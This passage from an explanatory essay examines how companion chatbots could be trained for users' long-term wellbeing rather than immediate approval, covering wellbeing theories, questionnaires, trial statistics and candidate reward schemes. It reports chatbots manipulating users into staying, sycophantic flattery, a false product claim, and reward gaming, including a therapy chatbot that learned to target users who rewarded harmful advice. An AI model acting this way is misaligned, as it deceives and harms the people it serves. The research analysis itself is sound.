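A company that counted messages would record the extra ones as engagement, although enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

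User complaints also may not expose the hint, the most effective tactic. In a later experiment, people were more likely to want to quit the app after reading a reply in which the chatbot pleaded or grabbed the user's arm. Those who read the hint were no more likely to want to quit than those who read a neutral goodbye.

These experiments measured a minute or two of extra conversation with a chatbot people had just started using. They don't show that a hint at bedtime makes regular users lose much sleep. But for the nurse, even a short delay at half past nine in the morning comes when she most needs to stop.

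### By-products of training and business goals

The audit doesn't show whether the companies wanted their chatbots to discourage users from leaving. Many characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI have a dramatic personality, and a language model trained on thousands of love stories could produce a jealous goodbye without anyone asking for one. The apps' business models don't simply explain the behaviour either. Chai carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five apps, while Replika carried none and had more than twice that rate.

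*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists badly chosen training objectives and commercial incentives as separate causes of harm. With GPT-4o, the objective seems to have been the problem. OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT, but it withdrew an update once the flattery became obvious, which suggests the flattery was unintended, although public criticism would have given it a reason to withdraw the update anyway. By contrast, the developers of the companion chatbot XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for engagement, so if that keeps users talking longer than is good for them, the training is working as the company intended. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises.

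The two causes need different remedies. A company that has harmed users by mistake can fix the problem if it measures their wellbeing better, but one that profits from keeping users online has little reason to act on what it measures.

Many cases probably fall between accidental and deliberate manipulation. Suppose a company tests twenty versions of its chatbot every month and always keeps the one with the longest conversations. After a year, the chatbot might be very good at keeping users from leaving, even though no employee wrote a manipulative line or decided that it should have one. The first month's result could be an accident. But if the company learns why conversations are getting longer and keeps choosing versions the same way, it has made the harm part of how it does business.

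### Whether satisfied users know best

This argument may seem unfair to users. The nurse knows what the night was like, unlike a researcher who finds reply A shallow. If she gives it a thumbs-up, perhaps she needed reassurance to get to sleep. Alice, too, may have thought about her health and decided that a pleasant life mattered more to her than a long one. A company that overrules such users in the name of their wellbeing imposes its own idea of a good life on many people. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't suit everyone.

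This is a good reason to take users' judgement seriously, but a thumbs-up captures only a small part of that judgement. It shows that the nurse liked one reply, not whether she is glad to have spent every morning that month typing until ten. Knox and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a cigarette now and also wants to stop smoking. Both wishes are the smoker's own, but a record of what the smoker accepts in the moment would capture only the first.

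People also can't apply what they know about themselves if they don't realise what is influencing them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Someone who wanted an honest opinion about her quarrel could therefore have given a high rating to a chatbot instructed to take her side.

A developer could learn more by telling the nurse about such effects and asking her, some months later, whether she is glad of the role the chatbot now plays. If she says yes, she may have weighed the effects and found that the chatbot helps her. But she could also say yes because the chatbot has made her easier to satisfy, as Alice's assistant did to her over several months.

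## What long-term wellbeing is and how it can be measured

A developer needs some idea of what being better off means to tell whether a user is better off or only easier to satisfy. It is often obvious how a user is doing. Someone who sleeps badly, misses her friends and wishes she could use the chatbot less is doing badly by almost any standard, but people who seem content are harder to judge.

Suppose the nurse's colleague, who moved to the city knowing nobody, made two friends in her first few months but has since stopped seeing them. She talks to her chatbot every evening instead. She sleeps well, doesn't feel lonely and says she is happy. Philosophers would disagree about how well her life is going, and their disagreement affects what a developer should measure.

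### Pleasure, desire and friendship

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If the colleague enjoys her evenings more than before, and this lasts, a hedonist has to count her as better off. The hedonist might still worry about her future, since the company could change or withdraw the chatbot after her friends have stopped calling.

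The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, and they wouldn't know it wasn't real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. The objection applies less strongly to the colleague, since she knows she is talking to a program. But if she enjoys feeling cared for, and nobody is caring for her, it still applies to that part of her enjoyment.

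Desire theories hold that people do well when they get what they want. Economists adopted this approach because choices are easier to observe than pleasure, and training on user approval rests on a similar idea. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that brings no pleasure, but those who take it wake each morning with a strong desire for more and suffer if they don't get it. The supply is free and endless. The simplest desire theory counts every satisfied desire, so it has the strange implication that each dose improves the addict's life. A chatbot that people want more and like less would also score well by this standard.

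Desire theorists can avoid this result by prioritizing what people want for their lives as a whole. But people may not know what they are missing. An orphan raised in a monastery may choose to remain a monk because he doesn't know what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. A teenager who has always confided in chatbots might be in a similar position. Some desire theorists therefore consider what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The colleague has had friends and knows what she gave up. If she also understood how the company trained her chatbot and still preferred it, these theorists would have little reason to say she was doing badly.

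Objective list theorists believe that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, the colleague has lost something important even if she is content. Critics call such theories elitist. Hybrid theorists answer some of this criticism by claiming that friendship benefits people only if they enjoy or want it. They can explain why a chatbot is a poor substitute for the colleague's friends without implying that she would gain from dinners she hates.

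In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define wellbeing broadly, as how well people function and how their lives turn out over the longer term, without choosing between these theories. They look for signs such as less regret, progress toward goals and better relationships. This is enough for most users, but it doesn't settle the colleague's case, because she regrets nothing and her relationships are worse only if the one with the chatbot doesn't count.

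### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

Basic Psychological Needs Theory is a more specific guide for developers. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues apply its three needs to relationships with AI. Competence is the experience of mastering a task or an area of life. Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are really one's own. Relatedness is a sense of belonging and connection to others.

Because the theory defines relatedness as an experience, it doesn't settle whether the colleague's chatbot can meet that need. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues think AI companions may meet it in some ways. But the theory gives a developer more to ask about than whether the colleague is content, such as whether she could still make a friend if she wanted one, and whether she chose to spend these evenings with the chatbot or drifted into it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) covers similar ground with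 three dimensions (cognitive capacity, relational health, and agency and identity) and adds a fourth for how people feel.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues draw a dilemma from each need. The one about competence is between what helps a person now and what helps her later. If the nurse asks the chatbot to write a difficult message to her manager, she gets immediate relief, but she might gain more in the long run by struggling through a draft herself. A developer could make help slightly harder to get so that people keep practising, but would still have to decide how much weight to give the future. When the nurse needs to be asleep by ten, getting the message written is probably more important than practising her writing.

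The dilemma about autonomy concerns the boundary between a person's own choices and the system's influence on them. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to. Suppose the nurse decides to leave the ward after thirty conversations about her manager. The chatbot may have helped her work out what she wanted, or its sympathetic replies may have gradually persuaded her to leave. Her resignation letter might not show which happened. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that it remains hard to distinguish a legitimate change of mind from undue influence.

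The dilemma about relatedness is that an AI companion can be valuable to someone but also conflict with their need for human connection. The conflict is sometimes direct, as when chatbots have told people to leave their wives, but it can also be indirect, if easy conversations with a chatbot make people worse at compromise.

A chatbot that serves one need may neglect another. If it keeps urging the colleague to ring her old friends, it may protect her relationships, but it also pressures her to live as its developer thinks she should.

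### Four questionnaires and what they miss

In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues used four short questionnaires to measure how people were doing before and after. For general wellbeing they used the WHO-5, which the WHO (2024) now publishes for anyone to use. People read five statements and rate how often each has been true over the last two weeks, from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Multiplying the sum by four gives a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and is a reason to check for conditions such as depression. The table shows invented answers from the nurse, first while she works nights and then after she moves to day shifts.

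| Statement | Working nights | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | 3 | 3 |
| I have felt calm and relaxed | 3 | 3 |
| I have felt active and vigorous | 2 | 2 |
| I woke up feeling fresh and rested | 1 | 4 |
| My daily life has been filled with things that interest me | 3 | 3 |
| Score (sum × 4) | 48 | 60 |

None of the statements mentions other people. The colleague could score 92 without having spoken to a friend in months.

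The trial measured loneliness with an eight-item version of the UCLA scale, the most common loneliness questionnaire. The full version has 20 items, such as "There is no one I can turn to", which people rate from "never" to "often". Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022), in *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, judged that seven items concern a lack of close ties and eleven a lack of wider company, while two, including "I am an outgoing person", don't measure loneliness. If a chatbot made someone feel better understood but more left out, her total score might therefore not change. The two common eight-item versions also contain different items, so studies that appear to use the same scale may not.

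Chatbots may also change how people answer loneliness questionnaires. Someone who can always turn to a chatbot may no longer agree that there is no one she can turn to. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer chatbots moved people's ratings of the AI about 14 points toward "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. If loneliness scores later fall, part of the drop could come from people counting the chatbot as company. Whether that is a mistake or a real improvement depends on which theory of wellbeing one accepts.

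The six-item Lubben scale measures social networks. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* lists its questions, three about relatives and three about friends. For each group, people report how many they hear from at least monthly, how many they could call on for help, and how many they can talk to about private matters. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people). According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, a total below 12 out of 30 indicates isolation and means that, on average, fewer than two people are available for each kind of contact.

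The colleague's lost friendships would probably show up on this scale. But the scale counts the people someone could confide in, so a friend the nurse could talk to about private matters still adds to the score even if the nurse now tells only the chatbot. The scale also can't distinguish someone who is content with few contacts from someone who is miserable with the same number.

The fourth questionnaire, the PHQ-GAD-4, covers symptoms of depression and anxiety in four questions. It can show that someone is suffering, but people without symptoms may still find their lives empty. It also overlaps with the WHO-5. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* gives a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and a longer depression questionnaire, so improvements on the PHQ-GAD-4 and the WHO-5 in the same trial shouldn't be counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

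Kirk and colleagues analysed all 23 questions together and found two groups, which they called emotional health and social health. The correlation between the two was only 0.39, so many people do well on one and poorly on the other, as the colleague probably would. Averaging the two would hide this difference. Zhang and colleagues, for example, scored the wellbeing of Character.AI users by averaging all six answers, so a happy person with no support and a less happy one with many friends could get the same score.

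### Why such scores make poor rewards

A reward model can score every chatbot reply as soon as it is written, but wellbeing is measured much less often. The OECD suggests including its short wellbeing module in national surveys "ideally at least annually". A company could ask users more often, but they would tire of answering, and the WHO-5 questionnaire asks about the previous two weeks as a whole.

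The scores also arrive late. If the nurse receives 20 replies on each of three mornings a week, she will have read 780 by the end of three months. A single score then covers all of them and doesn't show which replies helped. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful, such as approval or engagement.

Individual scores are also noisy. Schougaard, de Thurah and colleagues (2018), in *Test-retest reliability and measurement error of the Danish WHO-5 Well-being Index*, gave the WHO-5 twice to 554 people with epilepsy, typically about three weeks apart. They calculated that one person's score must change by about 24 points before we can be confident that the change is more than measurement error. *Test–retest reliability and measurement error of the WHO-5 Well-being Index*, a study of people with type 1 diabetes,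 found a threshold of about 19 points. But doctors consider a change of 10 points relevant, according to *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*. A chatbot could therefore make a real difference to the nurse's wellbeing without her own score reliably showing it.

Even a real change in wellbeing may have nothing to do with the chatbot. In the invented example, the nurse's score rose by 12 points because she stopped working nights. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being* found that among hospital employees, stress came before falls in wellbeing, so a stressful winter on the wards could make any chatbot that nurses use look harmful. If a system were rewarded based on these scores, its reward would mostly reflect nurses' working conditions.

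Researchers can deal with much of this by comparing large groups. If they assign people to two chatbots at random, night shifts and bad winters should affect both groups about equally. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference they want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no difference. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. To detect a difference as small as the 0.06 standard deviations in emotional health between Kirk and colleagues' personal and political groups, researchers would need

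2 × 7.84 / 0.0036 ≈ 4,400 people per group

Because the difference is squared, halving it would quadruple the number.

Kirk and colleagues were able to use about 1,000 people per group because they adjusted for starting scores. This removes variation due to how happy people already were. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, adjustment cuts the number of people required by 64%, to about 1,600. Their estimate was still imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.11.

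On the WHO-5, where the standard deviation among the Danish patients was 19.5 points, 0.06 standard deviations is about 1.2 points. Changing one answer by one step moves a person's score by 4 points. Such a small average loss could mean that everyone got slightly worse, but it could also mean that 6% of people got worse by a full standard deviation, or about 20 points, while everyone else stayed the same. A company with hundreds of millions of users should want to know which of these happened.

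### The charge of paternalism

A company that trains its chatbot to promote users' wellbeing, and not only to win their approval, can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of what an AI should do when its view of a user's long-term flourishing conflicts with what she says she wants. It also leaves open whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the right to define flourishing. A chatbot company seems a poor candidate, because it knows users only from their messages and makes money from those messages.

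However, a company can believe that friendship is good for people without pushing it on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalistic interference. Training a chatbot on users' approval isn't neutral either, because it favours what people want in the moment over what they want for their lives.

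Anderson and colleagues would make a wellbeing mode optional. Users would choose how much the chatbot challenged them. It would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it or switch the mode off. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still influence people. An optional mode may also fail to reach some of the people it could help most, because someone desperate for comfort is unlikely to ask to be challenged.

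Another reply is to judge the chatbot by the user's own standards, by asking whether she approves of her reliance on it after learning about its effects and thinking them over. Philosophers call this approval reflective endorsement. If the colleague knows what researchers have found about long-term use and wishes she relied on the chatbot less, a chatbot that encourages her to cut down is doing what she wants on reflection. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues similarly want systems that help people notice patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse if they knew about them.

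This reply to the charge of paternalism works best when the company asks the user what she would endorse on reflection. If the company only guesses, it can attribute its own view of a good life to her, which leaves it open to the same charge.

### Approval from someone the chatbot has changed

The colleague might well approve of her reliance. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, express reflective endorsement as a limit on regret:

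*D*(*τ*; *θ*ₜ) ≤ *ε*

In this formula, *τ* is everything that happens over the period of use, including changes in the person's beliefs and preferences, and *θ*ₜ is her preferences at the end. *D* measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the developer will accept. But the chatbot partly shapes her final preferences. If a year of effortless conversation with it has made her impatient with friends, she will hardly regret losing them, and the chatbot will pass the test.

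Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran want limits on manipulation and a condition they call inner coherence, which restricts how much conflict a system may create between a person's immediate wants and her goals, identity and values. The coherence condition would flag the colleague's chatbot use if she spent every evening with the chatbot but still thought of herself as someone who turns up for her friends. If she stopped thinking of herself that way, the conflict would disappear and the condition would no longer flag her use.

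In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warmer chatbot left people more interested in AI companionship but no healthier. This gives some reason for concern, because participants' preferences had changed somewhat by the time they gave their opinions at the end. About 93% said they had enjoyed the study. Enjoying a paid study is much less than endorsing a relationship, but it does show how easily people can be pleased with something that hasn't improved their health.

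Still, influence alone doesn't discredit someone's approval. Teachers, friends and therapists also change what people want, and a man whose wife taught him to love opera isn't wrong to be glad of it. The colleague's approval would deserve more trust if she still approved after spending a few weeks without the chatbot and hearing a frank account of how the company trained it. It would also help to know what she had said at the start. If she wrote in January that she wanted the chatbot to help her until she had made friends, her contentment in December needs more explanation than if she had never wanted to make friends.

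How a developer words a question also affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often form preferences while answering, and that they favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. The colleague may say yes if asked whether she is glad to have had support this year, but hesitate if asked whether she is glad to have spent 300 evenings with a chatbot. Researchers could give different people different wordings and trust the result more if the answers agree.

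### What measurement costs in privacy

All of these checks require people to reveal more about themselves, and chatbot users already reveal a lot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. Wellbeing surveys would add depression and loneliness scores to the record of users' conversations. A company could use that record to protect users or to work out when they are least likely to cancel. The record would also include information about people who never agreed to take part, such as the nurse's partner and the patient who died.

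Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring wellbeing could encourage surveillance. They propose that companies collect as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. This protects privacy but makes the results less representative. In the Danish study, only 34% of the patients answered both times, and those who didn't tended to report poorer health. Users who feel ashamed of how much they rely on a chatbot may be just as hard to reach.

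How much privacy people have to give up depends on how the company wants to use the scores. To compare two versions of a chatbot, it needs about 4,400 volunteers for each, who could send their answers to outside researchers with no access to their conversations. To reward the chatbot for each user's wellbeing, the company would have to collect scores from everyone and link them to what they had typed. It would then know a lot about the nurse's state of mind, but her score would still be too noisy to show whether the chatbot had helped her.

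## Training objectives that could track long-term wellbeing

To train a chatbot for wellbeing, a company needs a measure that it can collect more often than wellbeing itself and that still tracks how well people's lives are going. Researchers have suggested several alternatives to users' immediate approval. Each needs different data, and each could reward a chatbot that does its users little good, though for different reasons.

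### Ratings given with hindsight

The smallest change would be to ask users for the same rating later and train the reward model on that rating, leaving the rest of the process unchanged. At eight in the morning, the nurse might give full marks to a reply telling her that she did everything she could. A week later, after discussing the night with a colleague, she might realise that the chatbot could not have known this and lower her rating.

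In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer chatbots had lost most of their early lead in engagement by the twentieth conversation. A reward model trained on engagement ratings from late conversations would therefore still give warmth a higher score, but by a smaller margin. Helpfulness ratings might work better, because the warmer chatbots had no clear advantage in helpfulness at any point in the month-long trial. But late ratings are slow to collect, and they leave out people who have already stopped using the product.

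Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to get the benefit of hindsight without the wait. They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. With ordinary training, the user rates the conversation before she knows how her purchase will turn out, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rating comes at the end of four steps:

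1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted.
4. The evaluator, also a language model, compares two such experiences and picks the better one.

The chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their purchases, while training with hindsight raised both. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution.

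They then had 200 people shop in an invented store with a chatbot trained one way or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

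Emotional support is a much harder case than buying a television, which either has 8K resolution or doesn't, as the buyer soon finds out. To judge a reply to the nurse, the simulation would have to predict whether she will sleep, ask a colleague about the night and keep confiding in her partner. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to exploit mistakes in the simulated outcomes, since those don't depend on what it says. That protects users from deception, but not from the simulation's mistaken assumptions about people. If it assumes that reassured people recover faster, training will produce reassurance even if the assumption is false.

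### What recommender systems learned from surveys

Social media and video companies have dealt with a similar problem for years. Most large platforms choose what to show people mainly by predicting what they will click, watch or share, and many also use survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what 18 specialists, including staff from seven major platforms, learned from doing this.

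A platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model to predict the answers and uses the predictions to rank posts for everyone. Five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys. *USM* (2024) describes a model of this kind that takes facts about the user and the post as inputs. A chatbot company could do the same by asking one user in a thousand whether last night's conversation was worth the time.

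Predictions of survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounts for around 4% of the variation. The wording of the answer options also matters a good deal. People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered mostly superlatives, ending in "absolutely outstanding".

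Even weak predictions can improve what people see. In a 15-day test at Facebook, using predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with more users coming back over the long term, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Even large changes to how platforms rank content typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to favour "meaningful social interaction" and found that general wellbeing was no different in a group that had gone six months without the change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. One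 platform concluded that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, for example, but could hardly raise anyone's general wellbeing.

The effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial was 0.06 standard deviations, close to what social media platforms found. Chatbots could still have larger effects, since a conversation about a patient's death may affect someone more than the order of posts in a feed. A developer would probably learn more from a narrow question, such as whether a conversation kept the user up later than she had planned, than from asking how satisfied she is with her life.

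### Predicting later wellbeing from early signals

A company may not be able to wait a year to see how a new version affects people, but it could try to predict the result from their first month. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a method for this. They combine several early signals into one prediction of the later outcome:

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

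Here *Y* is the outcome the company cares about, *S* is the set of early signals, and *X* is what the company knew about the person beforehand. The formula gives the average later outcome for people with the same signals and background. To use it, the company follows one group of people for a year to learn how early signals relate to later wellbeing. It then randomly assigns a second group to the old or new chatbot, records their signals for a month, and compares the outcomes the formula predicts for each chatbot.

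In the simplest case, the company multiplies the new version's effect on each signal by how strongly that signal predicts the outcome, then adds up the results. Suppose that in the first group, each extra hour of sleep a night went with 4 more points on the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire a year later, and each extra person someone confided in went with 3 more. The new version adds a quarter of an hour of sleep but leaves people with half a confidant fewer on average. Its predicted effect is

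0.25 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5

The company would expect a small loss, even though its users are sleeping better.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early results related to later ones. They then predicted Riverside's long-term results from people's first six quarters there. The prediction was close to the programme's actual effects over nine years, and its standard errors were 35% smaller than those of an estimate made from the final results.

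The method depends on three assumptions. The company has to assign versions fairly, which randomisation ensures. The early signals also have to capture the new version's whole effect on the outcome. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores miss. Similarly, a chatbot might make the nurse less patient with disagreement without changing her sleep or number of confidants within a month. The company couldn't detect such a gap from the two groups of data. Finally, the signals have to predict the outcome equally well in both groups.

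Signals and outcomes can also share a hidden cause. People with kind families may sleep better now and be happier next year, so the company would overestimate how much sleep improves happiness. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also addresses hidden causes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora in which predictions from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

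Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the specialists thought that effects rarely change direction over time. The best public evidence for this comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which examined past experiments at Netflix. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 95% of them, the decision to launch a feature would have been the same at two weeks as at two months.

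The exceptions are closer to the problem with chatbots. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into rewording their searches, which might have looked like engagement, but they then lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. A chatbot whose vague reassurance keeps the nurse asking the same question could look successful in its first weeks, as the worse Bing results might have.

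A more fundamental problem with this industry evidence is that the platforms were predicting business outcomes such as retention and revenue rather than wellbeing. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a policy based on predicted 18-month revenue did well, whereas policies based directly on the first months' revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Someone who can't stop using a chatbot would count as a success by these measures, so a company could have a very accurate index of retention that rewards it for making people dependent.

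Using an index as a training reward would also be more likely to make it unreliable than using it to compare two finished versions. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending notifications every seven days. More people are then active on day 7, but activity that day no longer predicts activity on day 60 well. Similarly, if a chatbot were rewarded whenever users mentioned confiding in someone, it might learn to ask leading questions about their friends. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. A company could use an index to choose between versions, provided it ran some year-long trials to check that the index still predicted long-term wellbeing.

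### Putting a price on dependence

A developer can also keep training on approval and subtract something for signs of dependence. With Kirk and colleagues' measures, the score could be

engagement − *w* × separation distress

where the weight *w* says how many points of engagement the developer would give up to avoid one point of distress. The warmer chatbots added 11 points of engagement in the first conversation and 4 in the twentieth. They also added about 6 points of separation distress on average over the month. The table shows the net gain from making a chatbot warmer.

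| When people rated engagement | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | Gain disappears at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | +8 | +5 | −1 | *w* ≈ 1.8 |
| Twentieth conversation | +1 | −2 | −8 | *w* ≈ 0.7 |

With a weight of 1, training on first impressions would make the chatbot warmer, while training on ratings collected a month later would make it colder. Two developers who cared equally about dependence could therefore build quite different products if only one of them waited for the later ratings.

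The numbers illustrate the trade-off, but a developer can't determine the right weight from them. Points of engagement can't be naturally converted into points of sadness, and people also feel sad when they part from good friends. In the trial, people with more separation distress expressed more interest in AI companionship afterwards, which is some reason to treat the distress as a warning sign, though someone the chatbot had helped might give the same answers.

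A chatbot could also avoid the penalty in unhelpful ways. Separation distress peaked with moderately warm chatbots and was lower with the warmest version. Training could therefore reduce distress by making a chatbot so warm that it was overbearing, or so cold that nobody would miss it. If the company measured distress from users' messages, the chatbot might learn to change the subject when users said they would miss it, which would lower the recorded distress without changing how they felt.

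The developer could set a limit on distress instead of a weight. Training would then maximise approval while keeping users' average distress less than, say, 3 points above that of people using a colder chatbot. Software can do this by raising *w* when distress exceeds the limit and lowering it when distress is below the limit. People may find a limit easier to discuss than a weight, but someone still has to choose it.

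A better training objective would penalise the harms that separate dependence from ordinary reliance, such as lost sleep, cancelled plans and failed attempts to cut down. The model would then receive no penalty if a user was sad to say goodbye to it but slept well and saw her friends. Chat logs often miss these harms, so the company would have to ask users about them.

### Criteria written by experts

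Experts can judge some things about a reply that users can't. A therapist reading the nurse's conversation might recognise a loop of reassurance-seeking that feels to her like being understood. To use this knowledge in training, a developer can have experts write a list of criteria with points attached, then have a language model check each reply against it. A list for the nurse's first message might look like this:

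- The reply acknowledges that the night was upsetting (+2).
- It doesn't claim to know whether she missed something (+3).
- It mentions someone who was there and could go over the night with her (+2).
- It suggests that nobody else would understand (−5).

The total score replaces the rater's preference or is added to it. Experts have to spend time writing the list, but a model can then apply it to millions of replies without anyone having to follow users for months.

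HealthBench, a test that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, shows one way a training objective could go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion even if it is less useful to the reader. To adjust for length, OpenAI subtracts about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on the main version of the test.

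A scoring checklist for emotional support would reward the same habit. A chatbot could earn points by acknowledging the nurse's feelings, explaining hindsight bias, recommending a colleague, suggesting a breathing exercise and giving a helpline number in one reply. She might prefer two sentences at eight in the morning. If mentioning her partner earns 2 points, the chatbot could also do that in every reply until she stopped noticing.

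A list of criteria for single replies would also miss repeated reassurance-seeking, because the fifth reassurance may look as good as the first. The grader would need to see the earlier conversations, and the experts would have to say when a reply should do something other than comfort the person. They may disagree, and their criteria are only predictions about what helps, so someone would still have to test whether people who get high-scoring replies end up better off.

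### Simulated users followed over many sessions

If the harm builds up over months, a developer could train the chatbot on simulations that cover months of use. For example, one language model would play a nurse who writes to the chatbot after each of ninety bad shifts. Between conversations, the simulation would update how she slept, whom she spoke to and how much she wanted to go back. The chatbot's reward would depend on how she was doing at the end. A company could run thousands of these simulations overnight without putting anyone at risk, and could represent isolated people and others whom real trials often miss.

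The simulated nurse can only become dependent in ways that the model simulating her allows. If its developers assume that warm replies make her talk to her partner less, training will produce a cooler chatbot. If they assume that warmth gives her the confidence to talk to him, training will produce a warmer one. Either result would reflect the developers' assumption and teach the company nothing about real nurses. A chatbot may also learn to exploit quirks in the simulation that real people don't share. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to pick out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice, which shows how good models are at finding weaknesses to exploit.

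Before trusting a simulation's predictions about the sixth month of chatbot use, a developer could check whether it reproduces Kirk and colleagues' results for the first month. Simulated people should, for example, find the warmer chatbots less engaging over time but become sadder about parting from them. Failing this check would be a good reason to discard the simulation, but passing it would be weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the users of most concern don't keep to short, scheduled conversations like those in the study.

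### Goals the user sets in advance

A developer could also ask people, before they are upset, what they want. On a day off, the nurse might write that she wants to wind down within twenty minutes after a shift and still tell her partner about bad shifts. The developer would include this goal in the reward model's input along with the conversation, so a reply that kept her typing for an hour would score badly even if she enjoyed it.

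The advantage is that a goal written in January records what the nurse wanted before six months of conversations could influence her.

The nearest evidence comes from settings that let people control what recommender systems show them, and it isn't encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use these settings, apart from choosing whom to follow. When Meta let people hide the number of likes, only 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Prompts and more visible controls helped, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold.

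A chatbot could ask users what their goals are, which is easier than sending them to a settings page. But specialists at the workshop doubted that people who ignore a button would write full sentences about what they want. If most users never set a goal, the chatbot will treat them according to the company's default, and the objective will reflect the company's idea of a good life more often than the user's.

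Goals also go out of date, so the nurse needs to be able to change hers, but a request for "ten more minutes" at half past eight shouldn't be enough to cancel it. Asking her to review the goal once a month, on a day off, might be a reasonable compromise.

### What OpenAI tests for

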